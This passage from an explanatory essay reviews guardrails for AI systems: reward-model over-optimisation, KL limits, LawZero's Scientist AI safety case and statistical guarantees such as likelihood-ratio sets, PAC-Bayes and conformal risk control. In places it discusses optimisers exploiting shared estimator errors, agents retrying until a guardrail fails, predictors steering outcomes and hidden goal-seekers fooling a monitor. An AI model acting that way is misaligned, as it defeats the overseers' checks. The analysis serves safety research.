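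In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, neither pessimistic score led to over-optimisation, but a plain average did when the labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, the ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% without label noise and up to about 75% with it. Under reinforcement learning, the pessimistic scores reduced over-optimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty, weighted at 0.01, for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty weight of 0.2, which considerably reduced performance.

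Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human-labelled data. They trained five language models from scratch with different seeds, then made five reward models from each, giving 25 for each task and model size. The 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models built from different language models each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time in two of the three tasks.

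On a summarisation task, a larger reward model compared the selected summaries with those of the unoptimised model. It rated the selected summary higher 85.3% of the time when a single reward model had chosen it, 87.3% when the choice came from an ensemble whose members shared their original training, and 90% when the ensemble's members did not share it. More diverse ensembles did better, but even they failed when all their members made the same mistake. In a dialogue task, lists made up about 8% of the answers in the human data and about half of the answers after reinforcement learning against an ensemble. In the summarisation task, summaries doubled in length.

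Eisenstein and colleagues explain that optimisation can move a language model's answers far from the training data, into regions where all the reward models in an ensemble extrapolate in the same wrong way. The models then agree, so a penalty for disagreement has no effect. Separate inference runs can also share errors, but with reward models the optimiser favours answers that exploit those errors.

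Later work has produced ensembles that need less computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one network three separate output layers and found that it performed about as well as three full reward models. But *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles that vary small adapters inside the network resisted over-optimisation better than ensembles that vary only the output layer. This fits Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that ensembles work better when their members have less in common.

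All these experiments measure the average quality of answers. They show that selection can find errors shared by a whole ensemble, but not how often it would lead a guardrail to approve an action that causes a rare catastrophe.

### Limiting the search

One reply is to make the optimiser weaker. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for this. Under the paper's assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent that chooses its actions to reach outcomes a fixed objective rates highly will end in catastrophe, unless the objective contains a huge amount of information about what people want. Suppose safety requires performance of at least 0.5, pursuing an arbitrary goal would give about 0.01, and an agent could bring about any particular outcome in at most one case in a billion. The objective then has to contain about 2.3 billion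 bits of information.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that, for any amount of information above zero, some objective combined with some limited degree of optimisation does better than a policy that knows nothing about the world. So a useful limit exists, but developers would still have to find it. The main theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others, although the paper extends it to groups of outcomes that share the same value.

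Limiting the search also requires counting how many actions the optimiser has tried. In best-of-n sampling that number is n, but it is less obvious for an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which has already searched during training. An agent that is allowed to retry whenever the guardrail blocks it is also searching. After 1,000 attempts with the 11% actions described above, the chance that one gets through is again 74%.

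### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers often keep an optimised model close to its original version by penalising the KL divergence between them. Aouad and colleagues prove that if rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and the original policy chooses without regard to them, a KL divergence of at most K can raise the average reward by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

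The same proof gives a limit on how much selection can cause harm to be underestimated. When K is 0.5, the estimate for the chosen action is too low by at most σ on average. Best-of-1,000 sampling has a divergence of about 5.9, which gives a limit of 3.4σ, close to the exact value of 3.2σ. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow with the logarithm of the amount of preference data.

Staying close to the trusted policy protects much less against rare disasters. If the trusted policy causes harm with probability 0.1%, a policy within a KL divergence of 5.9 could cause it with a probability of about 90%. Guaranteeing a probability below 0.2% requires a divergence below about 0.0004, but the divergence could reach 150 in the reinforcement-learning runs of Coste and colleagues. The guarantee also depends on someone having established the 0.1% figure for the trusted policy.

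In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar amount of optimisation, so a KL limit chosen for one method may not suit the other.

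### Keeping the risk estimator out of training

If developers reward an agent for passing the guardrail, training will favour whatever passes, including actions whose harm the guardrail underestimates. They could instead train the agent without the guardrail's estimates and use the guardrail only afterwards. Bengio and colleagues' list of open problems includes how to ensure that an agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

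The experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that a separate estimator helps if it is different enough from the one used to train the agent. Reward models with different pretraining gave the selected answers much lower scores than the model that had selected them did. Reward models with the same pretraining still scored those answers too highly. An estimator kept out of the agent's training can therefore have the same weaknesses as one used in it, if both had the same pretraining.

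Separation also has to cover the developers' own decisions. Suppose they train 100 agents, test each with the separate estimator and deploy the one with the lowest estimated harm. They have then optimised against that estimator, even though no agent received its scores. If the agents are equally harmful and the estimator's errors are independent and normal with mean zero, the deployed agent's estimated harm will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations too low.

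## How does the Scientist AI safety case deal with prediction errors?

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the safety case for the Scientist AI, argues that errors in the system's central neural network are very unlikely to line up in the way that serious harm would require. It doesn't prove a limit on those errors. LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, published the paper in July 2026. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio summarised the idea as "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". The paper counts a system as honest, even if it is sometimes wrong, when its answers depend only on its prior, its model class and its data, and not on the consequences of giving them.

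### The Predictor and its guardrail

The network, called the Predictor or Q, takes a context x and a statement y and estimates the posterior probability that y is true given x. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, Q estimates a 5% probability that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. Unlike the approximate posteriors in earlier examples, Q gives probabilities for statements rather than whole theories.

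Before training, a program labels each item of data either as a fact, such as a measurement or a proof, or as a record that somebody said something. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, Q would learn about the people making the claims without having to treat the claims as true. A second network, the Explainer, proposes statements that might bear on a question, such as "the valve has the wrong seal", and Q gives each one a probability. The system can average over several sets of proposals, which should reduce inference error, but the average will still leave out any danger that neither network has learned to consider.

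The guardrail asks Q for two harm probabilities, p₁ if the system releases its answer and p₀ if it withholds it. It then calculates the rise in log-odds:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

Here Δ is a rise in log-odds, and a negative value counts as zero. If Δ is at least the threshold C, the system returns "no prediction" instead of the answer (Definition 5.11). Bengio and colleagues say that designers should choose C conservatively to allow for estimation error.

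LawZero illustrates this with a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. Q estimates a 55% chance that they would, and the guardrail estimates a 30% chance of harm if the user learns this, so the system withholds the answer. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, answering would raise the log-odds of harm by 3.7.

When probabilities are small, a change in log-odds reflects the relative change in probability. With C at 0.5, the guardrail blocks an answer that raises the probability of harm from one in a million to two in a million, a log-odds increase of 0.69. But it allows an answer that raises the probability from 10% to 11%, a log-odds increase of 0.11, even though the second increase in probability is 10,000 times as large. An advantage of using log-odds is that an error cancels if it multiplies both odds by the same factor.

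Unlike the 2024 bound, the guardrail averages the probability of harm over theories, so a dangerous theory with little posterior weight has little effect on the decision, even if Q equals the exact posterior P.

### Can designers set the margin without an error bound?

Suppose each of the two log-odds estimates may differ from its exact value under P by up to η. The estimated rise can then be too low by 2η. To keep the exact rise below a limit A, designers have to set

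$$C = A - 2\eta$$

If designers are willing to let an answer double the odds of harm, A is 0.69. If Q may be wrong about each of the odds by a factor of ten, 2η is 4.6 and C would have to be −3.9. Because Δ is never below zero, a guardrail with a threshold of zero or less withholds every answer. With A at 0.69, the guardrail can release an answer only if Q's odds are always within a factor of about 1.4 of the exact ones, or if the two errors are known to cancel. Designers therefore need to know η before they can say whether a useful threshold exists.

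Bengio and colleagues add a margin for prediction error in Claim 4.18. If the estimate Q is within δ of the posterior probability P, then P is below a limit whenever Q is below the limit minus δ. This is correct, but δ has to be extremely small for rare harms. With δ at 0.1 percentage points, an estimate of one in a million is compatible with a posterior probability of one in a thousand. Keeping the odds within a factor of 1.4 at one in a million requires a δ of about 4 × 10⁻⁷.

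The design raises very small probabilities to a floor before it calculates log-odds, so errors below the floor don't affect the calculation. But with a floor of 0.1%, the calculation would show no increase if an answer raised the probability of harm from one in a million to one in a thousand.

The paper doesn't provide a value for δ. Bengio and colleagues assume only that large errors become rare as training continues, without saying how quickly. They use this assumption to derive a property they call epistemic caution (Proposition 4.14). For example, Q fails to be cautious if it gives harm a probability below 1% when the posterior probability is above 2%. The share of questions where this happens tends to zero, because each involves an error of more than one percentage point and the paper already assumes that errors of that size become rare.

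The Scientist AI safety case also suggests asking Q about the posterior itself. Whether P puts the probability of harm below 1% is a mathematical fact once the prior and data are fixed. Under Proposition 4.16, with enough data and computation, Q's estimates for statements that follow from the data approach those of the ideal posterior. In principle this includes statements about P, so Q could eventually estimate its own accuracy. Before then, a network that has missed the theory about the wrong seal will probably also estimate that the posterior probability of harm is low.

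The guardrail's questions may be especially hard to answer because they compare what happens if the system releases an answer with what happens if it doesn't, and only one of these can occur. Fornasiere and colleagues say that accurately evaluating such hypothetical questions is an open problem.

In the appendix on intractable posteriors, Bengio and colleagues say that margins should be proportional to the approximation error and that the system should abstain when uncertainty is large. Both require some measure of the error. They list a separate estimator of the error in the guardrail's risk estimates as future work, and developers would have to show that this estimator is accurate too.

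### Bounding the chance of a dangerous Predictor

The main theorem avoids δ by addressing the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The network's starting weights and the order of the data are random, so the same training procedure can produce many different Predictors. Bengio and colleagues try to show that the probability of producing a dangerous one is low.

The Scientist AI safety case defines danger relative to a fixed harmful event H, such as the system taking actions that make it harder for people to inspect or shut it down. A Predictor is dangerous if, according to P, using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit A_safe compared with never answering. A_safe applies to the whole deployment, while C applies to one answer.

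The training loss measures how far a Predictor is from P and is zero only if they are equal. Bengio and colleagues divide Predictors into loss bands, so that those in the same band have nearly the same loss. Theorem 5.26 states that, at every training step t,

$$\Pr[\text{the Predictor at step } t \text{ is dangerous}] \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

R_shell is the largest dangerous fraction in any loss band before training, when the weights are random. C_bad, which is unrelated to the threshold C, is an enrichment factor. It limits how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction within a band:

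$$\Pr[\text{dangerous at step } t \mid \text{band } B] \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} \times \Pr[\text{dangerous at the start} \mid \text{band } B]$$

The no-large-enrichment condition limits how much training can increase the fraction of Predictors that are dangerous. For example, if at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band at the start, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

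The proof starts with each band, where the dangerous fraction at step t is at most C_bad times the starting fraction, and the starting fraction is at most R_shell. The overall chance is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed C_bad × R_shell. Bengio and colleagues describe the theorem as algebraic once one grants the condition.

The condition requires only that C_bad be finite, so a large enough number easily satisfies it. If one Predictor in a billion is dangerous at the start and training makes all of them dangerous, the condition still holds with C_bad at a billion, but the theorem then guarantees only that the chance of danger is at most 100%. The safety claim therefore depends on evidence that both C_bad and the initial chance of danger are small.

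| Step in the argument | Support |
|---|---|
| Q approaches P on nearly all questions as computation grows | Assumed |
| Confident errors then become rare | Proved from that assumption |
| The chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, given the no-large-enrichment condition |
| R_shell is small | Argued, with a calculation for an idealised case |
| C_bad is small | Argued |
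| The guardrail keeps total risk within A_safe when Q equals P | Assumed |

### Why training should not favour dangerous errors

The argument for a small C_bad is that training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers. Otherwise, a Predictor could become more accurate by making its predictions come true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer on Brazil's World Cup team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match.

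*Consequence-invariant training* rules out reinforcement learning on the real-world effects of answers. It also rules out choosing between saved versions of the network based on what happened after deployment. Developers can't even train Q to prevent H, because that would give Q a preference about outcomes. Only the guardrail and the code around it may act on predicted harm. Q may still learn to predict consequences, including those of its own answers.

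Bengio and colleagues define the property through relabellings of the future that leave the past and the prior unchanged. One example is to swap heads and tails in every future toss of a fair coin. Let σ be such a relabelling and σQ the Predictor that answers each question as Q would answer its relabelled version. The training loss J is consequence-invariant if

$$J(Q) = J(\sigma Q) \quad \text{for every such } \sigma$$

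If J rewarded Predictors for bringing about heads, swapping the labels would change the reward, so J would fail the test. The exact posterior passes the corresponding test, since relabelling leaves its answers unchanged (Proposition 5.3) because Bayes' rule uses only the prior and the fixed data.

The protection depends on which symmetries exist. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, partly in response to the Predictor's forecasts. Swapping up and down is a symmetry, so a consequence-invariant Predictor can't steer the number towards 10 from both sides, but it can steer it towards zero, which the swap leaves unchanged. Bengio and colleagues say that consequence invariance is difficult to test from a system's outputs, and they leave open exactly how the formal definition relates to the informal ban on rewarding consequences.

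Consequence-invariance removes one cause of systematic errors, but training can still produce them without rewarding harm. If the network underestimates the probability of detailed theories, as the 2025 proposal expected, it will also underestimate every danger that only those theories explain. Bengio and colleagues call any remaining link between training and danger an accidental correlation, and C_bad has to cover all such correlations.

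### How rare are dangerous Predictors?

The argument for a small R_shell is that some harms require many mistakes that fit together. Bengio and colleagues consider a mental-health chatbot that causes severe harm to 100 users, each over 100 critical turns of conversation. The guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns. If 1% of the Predictors in a loss band made any one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be

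$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$$

The paper presents this as an illustration and says that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a less extreme assumption changes the answer enormously, because nearly all the risk then comes from errors with a common cause, as it does with separate inference runs. Suppose one in 1,000 Predictors in the band lacks the theory that constant flattery can deepen a delusion, and that all 10,000 judgements depend on that theory. Then at least one in 1,000 Predictors makes all 10,000 errors, so the bound can't be lower than one in 1,000.

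The definition of a dangerous Predictor includes this case because it depends on the resulting risk, not on what caused the errors. Bengio and colleagues say that their sparsity argument covers both ordinary approximation errors and hidden goals. The argument is more convincing for hidden goals, because a network has to do something elaborate to deceive a guardrail across thousands of conversations, whereas missing one theory can make it fail to predict the same danger thousands of times.

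An appendix gives a geometric version of the argument. Suppose Q answers d questions, of which m are critical to the harm, and its errors point in a uniformly random direction in a space with one dimension per question. On average, the critical questions account for a share m/d of the total squared error. If H requires a larger share v, the dangerous fraction is at most

$$\exp\!\left[-\frac{d}{2}\left(v\ln\frac{v}{m/d} + (1-v)\ln\frac{1-v}{1-m/d}\right)\right]$$

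With 10,000 questions, 100 of them critical, and a required share of 10%, this is about 10⁻³¹⁴. If the required share is 1.2%, it is about 39%. The conclusion therefore depends on how concentrated the errors have to be, and on the assumption that they are equally likely to point in every direction.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous errors could stop being rare if they lie along "flat" directions, in which a Predictor can change a lot with little effect on its loss. Errors about rare dangers may well lie along such directions, even though the design requires safety questions to make up a non-negligible share of training. Suppose safety questions make up 1% of training, and one in 10,000 of them concerns a particular danger. If Q gives a harm probability of 0.1% on each question about that danger when the posterior gives 30%, and the loss is the relative entropy, the average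 loss rises by only about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶.

Developers also cannot measure R_shell by drawing random networks, because a useful Predictor has a much lower loss than almost any random network. Even the chance of guessing 1,000 yes-or-no answers all correctly is about 10⁻³⁰¹. For the bands that matter most, R_shell describes networks that developers would never obtain without training.

Goal-directed networks might not be rare among those that predict well. According to one commenter's summary, the LessWrong post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the model that best predicts the data is likely to be a consequentialist (a system that chooses what to do for the sake of its effects), because such systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb. The commenter was replying to a reader who objected that developers normally fit a model to past observations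 and extrapolate, which involves no attempt to influence the world. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique of the earlier proposal, also predicts that the design will suffer the same kinds of alignment failure as AI agents.

Bengio and colleagues answer that a hidden goal-seeker would have to either reveal its goals in the Explainer's reasoning or make a pattern of errors that the loss penalises. The argument about the loss is weaker if the errors occur only on rare questions, as in the calculation above. They concede that the Explainer might miss beliefs that the network can't express in words, so the design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

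### From one answer to a whole deployment

Even if Q matched P exactly, many small risks could add up. Suppose C is 0.01 and the system releases 1,000 answers, each of which raises the log-odds of harm by just under C. If these increases add up, they total nearly 10, which multiplies the odds of harm by about 22,000. A harm with a probability of one in a million would then have a probability of about 2%.

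Bengio and colleagues therefore need a separate assumption, called guardrail adequacy, that the whole deployment would stay within A_safe if Q equalled P. They suggest dividing A_safe among the answers, provided developers can show how the rises from separate answers combine. But Q must then be much more accurate. To keep the odds from doubling over 1,000 answers, each answer may raise them by only about 0.07%. If Q's two estimates can err in opposite directions, each estimate must be within about 0.035% of the correct odds, or no positive threshold is low enough to guarantee this limit.

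For readers who doubt the no-large-enrichment condition, the paper offers a simpler result. If Q converges to P and the guardrail is adequate, the risk of using Q approaches the risk of using P as training continues. The result doesn't require R_shell or C_bad to be small, but it gives no bound at any finite stage of training.

### What the safety case leaves out

The argument that coordination is rare doesn't cover the chemical plant's valve, because a single underestimate is enough to open it. Bengio and colleagues exclude from their argument any harm caused by honest, uncoordinated mistakes due to too little data or computation. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) gives the same restriction for a general audience, describing the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and "not an absolute guarantee".

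The theorem measures danger by P, so a Predictor that misses a hazard may count as safe if the data contain no sign of that hazard. Bengio and colleagues also assume that nobody has selected the training data to make the posterior cause harm.

Adversarial questions are also outside the paper's scope. Labelling the data gives some protection, because the system would treat "ignore previous instructions" as a record that somebody wrote those words, but it doesn't stop an agent from searching for actions whose harm Q underestimates. This limits how far the safety case applies to monitoring frontier AI systems, one of the main intended uses. In LawZero's announcement, its research director Iulian Serban calls the Scientist AI the ideal solution for this task. The paper also doesn't cover the safety of agents built around the Predictor.

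### Evidence for the two factors

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components of a safety case: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The LawZero paper is weakest on evidence, since it reports no experiments that measure R_shell or C_bad. Outside review could also help. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues warn that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can weaken a case that developers write for their own system. Their review of Google DeepMind's case raised new concerns that materially affected the case's scope.

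Bengio and colleagues propose training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. The search could refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare by finding many of them, but it could not confirm the claim. They also suggest testing whether quantities that guide training, such as gradient size, can predict which Predictors in a band are dangerous. If they can, C_bad may be large.

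Both tests rely on a definition of danger that uses P, which nobody can calculate for a realistic system. Developers could start with problems small enough to calculate the posterior exactly, such as the earlier toy experiment with 1,024 theories, and check whether a missed theory produces coordinated errors. But they would need about three million independent training runs, none producing a dangerous Predictor, to be 95% confident that the chance of producing one is below one in a million.

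## Which guarantees hold even if the inference is wrong?

The LawZero safety case needs dangerous prediction errors to be rare, and nobody has measured how rare they are. Some statistical guarantees don't require such errors to be rare. They still hold when the approximation q is poor, but they become looser, so a guardrail blocks more actions or the proved limit on harm is higher. These guarantees depend on other conditions, such as a complete list of theories or a large supply of labelled examples.

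### Likelihood-ratio sets

A guardrail can use q to forecast observations rather than to weigh theories. A forecaster gives a probability f(z) to every possible outcome z of the next observation. The forecaster might average the theories' predictions with the weights in q, or it might be a neural network that nobody understands. The only requirements are that it makes each forecast before seeing the outcome and that its probabilities add up to 1.

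Write Fₜ for the probability that the forecaster gave to the first t observations, which is the product of its separate forecasts. Write Lₜ(i) for the probability that theory i gave to the same observations, which is its likelihood. For the true theory i*, the expected value of the ratio after one more observation is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{F_{t+1}}{L_{t+1}(i^*)}\right] \;=\; \frac{F_t}{L_t(i^*)} \sum_{z:\,p_{i^*}(z)>0} p_{i^*}(z)\,\frac{f(z)}{p_{i^*}(z)} \;\le\; \frac{F_t}{L_t(i^*)}$$

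The true probabilities cancel, and what remains is a sum of the forecaster's probabilities, which can't exceed 1. The ratio starts at 1 and never rises on average, so Ville's inequality applies as it did to the posterior. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$L_t(i^*) \;\ge\; \delta\,F_t \quad \text{for all } t$$

A forecaster has at most a 5% chance of ever assigning the observed data at least 20 times the probability that the true theory assigns them. The likelihood-ratio set contains every theory that the forecaster has never beaten by this factor. With at least 95% probability, the true theory therefore always stays in the set, and the highest harm probability in the set is at least the true one at every step and for every action, including actions that an optimiser chose.

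In the three-theory example, theory 3 is true, but one version of q gave it no weight. Suppose a forecaster also gives theory 3 no weight from the start and averages the other two in proportion to their priors. Theory 3's likelihood is then about twice the forecaster's, and it needs only 5% of the forecaster's to enter the set, so the set includes theory 3 and the guardrail blocks the action. Leaving out theory 3, which predicts well, lowered the forecaster's likelihood and made it easier for theory 3 to qualify.

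Robbins and others developed this approach more than 50 years ago. *Universal Inference* (Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan, 2019) gives a simple version for independent data. An analyst fits any model to half the data, then keeps every theory whose likelihood on the other half is at least δ times the fitted model's. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (Kirschner, Krause and colleagues, 2025) unifies the sequential versions and shows how to use approximate inference in them.

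### The exact posterior as a special case

If the forecaster averages the theories with exact posterior weights, Fₜ is the denominator in Bayes' rule, and

$$\frac{L_t(i)}{F_t} \;=\; \frac{P_t(i)}{P_0(i)}$$

The set then contains every theory whose posterior weight is at least δ times its prior weight. For the true theory, this is the same minimum weight that supports the plausible set. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* gives the same guarantee as its prior-posterior ratio result, and adds that a prior with almost no weight near the truth makes the set wider but leaves it valid. The result does not cover a badly computed posterior. Replacing Pₜ(i) with q's weight for theory i would bring back all the earlier problems, since a theory that q omits would have a ratio of zero and be excluded from the set.

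The likelihood-ratio set has two advantages over the plausible set even when the posterior is exact. First, designers don't need to know a lower limit on the true theory's prior weight, which they needed to choose α for the plausible set. A theory stays in the likelihood-ratio set if it keeps at least a fraction δ of its own prior weight. Second, simple false theories drop out sooner. With a 300-bit true theory, removing a 20-bit false one from the likelihood-ratio set takes about 4.3 bits of evidence against it, relative to the average theory, compared with about 284 bits for the plausible set.

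With the likelihood-ratio set, however, the prior no longer limits far-fetched alarms. An alarmist copy of a theory adds a clause predicting disaster from the next action. The copy has the same likelihood as the original, so it stays in the set however long the clause is. The plausible set, with α above zero, excludes copies whose clauses are too long. If the collection contains every program, a guardrail based on the likelihood-ratio set will block everything new. Designers could exclude theories above a certain length, but they would then need to know that the true theory is shorter, the same knowledge they needed to choose α.

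### What a poor forecaster costs

Suppose the forecaster gives each of 1,000 gauge readings about 1% less probability than the true theory does. Its probability for all the readings together is then lower by a factor of about e¹⁰, or 22,000. A false theory stays in the set until the data are about 440,000 times less likely under it than under the truth, compared with 20 times if the forecaster matched the true theory. When q's weights were wrong by similar amounts, the designer had to know the size of the error and reduce α to match. Here the set grows automatically, so nobody has to know how bad the forecasts are.

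Variational inference can supply the threshold directly. Its ELBO is a lower bound on ln Fₜ for the exact Bayesian forecaster, and it falls short by KL(q‖P). Kirschner and colleagues prove that the set remains valid if the ELBO replaces ln Fₜ. The q that omitted theory 3 had a divergence of 0.0202, so this lowers the required likelihood by only 2%. If q had found only a peak with 1% of the posterior weight, the requirement would be 100 times lower. The direction of KL that gave so little warning of missing theories is exactly the price of using q in this way. (The ELBO itself has to be accurate, or at least not too high, and programs often estimate it from random samples.)

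The inequality would fail if the forecaster chose its predictions with hindsight, for example by using whichever theory turned out to fit best. For a finite collection of theories, dividing δ by the number of theories fixes this. In the toy problem, which has 1,024 theories, the requirement becomes 1,024 times lower. *Likelihood Ratio Confidence Sets for Sequential Decision Making* (Emmenegger, Mutný and Krause, 2023) offers another way to limit the damage from poor forecasts. It gives less weight to observations that the forecaster is likely to predict badly, and the guarantee still holds as long as each weight is fixed before its observation arrives.

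In well-behaved problems, guaranteeing validity makes confidence sets moderately larger. Wasserman and colleagues calculate that when estimating many averages at once, their set has about twice the radius of the standard one. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) also reports radii less than twice as large. But in a simulation that allowed a 10% rate of false rejections, the actual rate was close to zero, and *On the Precise Asymptotics of Universal Inference* (2025) finds that the method is prone to being extremely conservative.

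Gätzner and Kirschner (2026), in *Principled Confidence Estimation for Deep Computed Tomography*, tested the sequential version on neural networks that reconstruct images from X-ray scans. These networks can add plausible details that the measurements don't support. The forecaster predicted what the scanner would record from each new angle, and the set contained every image that fitted the readings well enough. In simulated scans of 300 images, each repeated ten times, the set excluded the true image in no more than the permitted 5% of runs, whichever reconstruction method made the forecasts.

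The sets differed greatly in size. For scans of a computer chip at the highest X-ray dose, the best network, a diffusion model, scored about 44,000 below the true image in log-likelihood, compared with 1.6 million for a classical method. An image could therefore be e⁴⁴⁰⁰⁰ times less likely than the true one and still be in the diffusion model's set. Even so, at high doses that set usually excluded copies of the true image rotated by one degree, while the classical method's set still included copies rotated by more than four degrees.

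### What the set leaves unverified

Gätzner and Kirschner could assume that the laws of X-ray absorption were known and only the image was uncertain. A guardrail has to treat the laws as uncertain too. Its guarantee still requires the collection of theories to include a true one. *Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models* (2023) stresses the same requirement for universal inference.

Wasserman and colleagues prove a weaker result for some collections that don't contain the true theory. If the data are independent and any mixture of two distributions in the collection is also in it, the set is likely to keep the distribution closest to the truth in relative entropy, provided the collection has one. For example, if a coin lands heads 95% of the time and the theories cover every probability from 10% to 90%, the set is likely to keep 90%. But the theory closest to the truth may still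 underestimate the probability of a rare explosion by a factor of a thousand.

Kirschner and colleagues also let a theory predict only some quantities, taking others as given. A theory about valves could predict each valve reading from the pressure and temperature at the time, without explaining either. The forecaster is then compared with the theory on valve readings alone, and the same cancellation works. If the theory is right about those readings, the probability that it ever drops out is at most δ, even if no theory of the whole plant is true. *Universal Inference with Composite Likelihoods* (2020) similarly extends the split-data method to cases where analysts know only some of the relationships among the variables.

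This makes some progress towards the bounds for partial theories that Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem. To limit harm from opening a valve, a guardrail would still need a partial theory that gives the right probability of harm for that action, and a separate forecast for each subject the theories cover.

The likelihoods must not be too low, either. Overestimating a theory's likelihood only keeps it in the set longer, so a proved upper bound is enough. Underestimating it is dangerous, and the designers of the Scientist AI expect this to happen with detailed theories. If each of 1,000 predicted probabilities is 1% too low, the guardrail has to lower its requirement by a further factor of 22,000, and this time the designer does need to know the size of the error.

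Finally, the guardrail has to find the most alarming theory in the set. Checking whether a given theory belongs to the set takes one likelihood calculation and no sum over all theories, which removes part of the inference problem. But to allow an action, the guardrail has to show that every theory predicting harm above C has a likelihood below δFₜ. Wasserman and colleagues point out that a statistical test needs only an upper limit on the highest likelihood. A relaxation or branch and bound could supply such a limit here too, but a heuristic search could not.

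### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds (short for "probably approximately correct") avoid theories of the world and limit how often a trained system makes mistakes. Suppose there are many possible guardrails, and developers fix a prior P₀ over them before seeing any data. They then collect n independent examples, each labelled as harmful or harmless, and choose any distribution q over guardrails. Write ê(q) for the average error rate on the examples, when a guardrail drawn at random from q judges each one, and e(q) for the true error rate. A standard bound states that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every q at once,

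$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat e(q)\,\|\,e(q)\big) \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{n}$$

Here kl is the relative entropy between two yes-or-no events with those probabilities.

The proof uses the inequality behind the ELBO. For any function g of a guardrail and any q,

$$\sum_i q(i)\,g(i) \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,P_0) + \ln \sum_i P_0(i)\,e^{g(i)}$$

Let g(i) be n times the relative entropy between guardrail i's observed and true error rates. For a single guardrail chosen in advance, the expected value of e^g is at most 2√n, so the expected value of e^g averaged over the prior is also at most 2√n. By Markov's inequality, that average exceeds 2√n/δ with probability at most δ. The average doesn't depend on q, so with probability at least 1 − δ the same limit applies for every q at once. Dividing by n and using the convexity of relative entropy gives the bound.

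The proof doesn't require q to be a good approximation of a Bayesian posterior. A poor q makes more errors or is further from the prior, and either raises the limit. Developers can also calculate the divergence between q and the prior, because they chose the prior, whereas the divergence between q and the exact posterior is unknown.

Suppose guardrails drawn from q make no errors on a million examples, and KL(q‖P₀) is 5,000. With δ at 5%, the right-hand side is (5,000 + 10.6) / 1,000,000, or 0.00501. When there are no observed errors, kl is −ln(1 − e), so the true error rate is at most

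$$1 - e^{-0.00501} \;\approx\; 0.5\%$$

If the guardrails had made 1,000 errors, the limit would be about 0.8%. To lower the limit to one in a million with the same divergence, developers would need about five billion examples without an error.

A divergence of 5,000 is small for a neural network. It is enough to specify one guardrail in about 7,200 bits, or 900 characters of plain text. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters, under a prior that gave every setting equal probability, would have a divergence of about 11 billion, and a million examples would give a limit of practically 100%. Developers can get a tighter limit by centring the prior on a network trained with other data, so that only the changes made with the new examples add to the divergence.

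### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control adjusts how cautious a finished system is until its average loss is low enough. Developers take a guardrail with a caution setting λ and n labelled cases that they didn't use for training. A case has a loss of 1 if the guardrail allows a harmful action and 0 otherwise, and raising λ must never increase the loss. If k(λ) is the number of harmful actions that the guardrail allows at setting λ, the developers choose the lowest setting for which

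$$\frac{k(\lambda)+1}{n+1} \;\le\; r^*$$

where r* is the risk target. The expected loss on the next case is then at most r*. With 999 cases and a target of 1%, for example, the guardrail may let through at most nine harmful actions.

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next case as one the guardrail gets wrong. If the developers knew the outcome of that case, they could choose the lowest setting that kept the average loss over all n + 1 cases within the target. The real rule is at least as cautious. The guarantee follows if the next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. This is true when the data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely, as it is for independent draws from one distribution.

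As with selective prediction, the guarantee holds even if the harm estimates are badly wrong. Bad estimates only make the rule select a stricter setting, which may block nearly everything.

This guarantee is also an average over both cases and possible calibration samples. Gätzner and Kirschner make the same point about medical images, where standard conformal coverage holds across the population but not for a specific object.

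### Counting harm-free trials

Developers can also skip the harm estimates and test the whole system. If each independent trial causes harm with probability p, the chance of n trials without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below one in a million, this chance has to be at most 5% when p is one in a million, which is where the earlier figures of three million come from:

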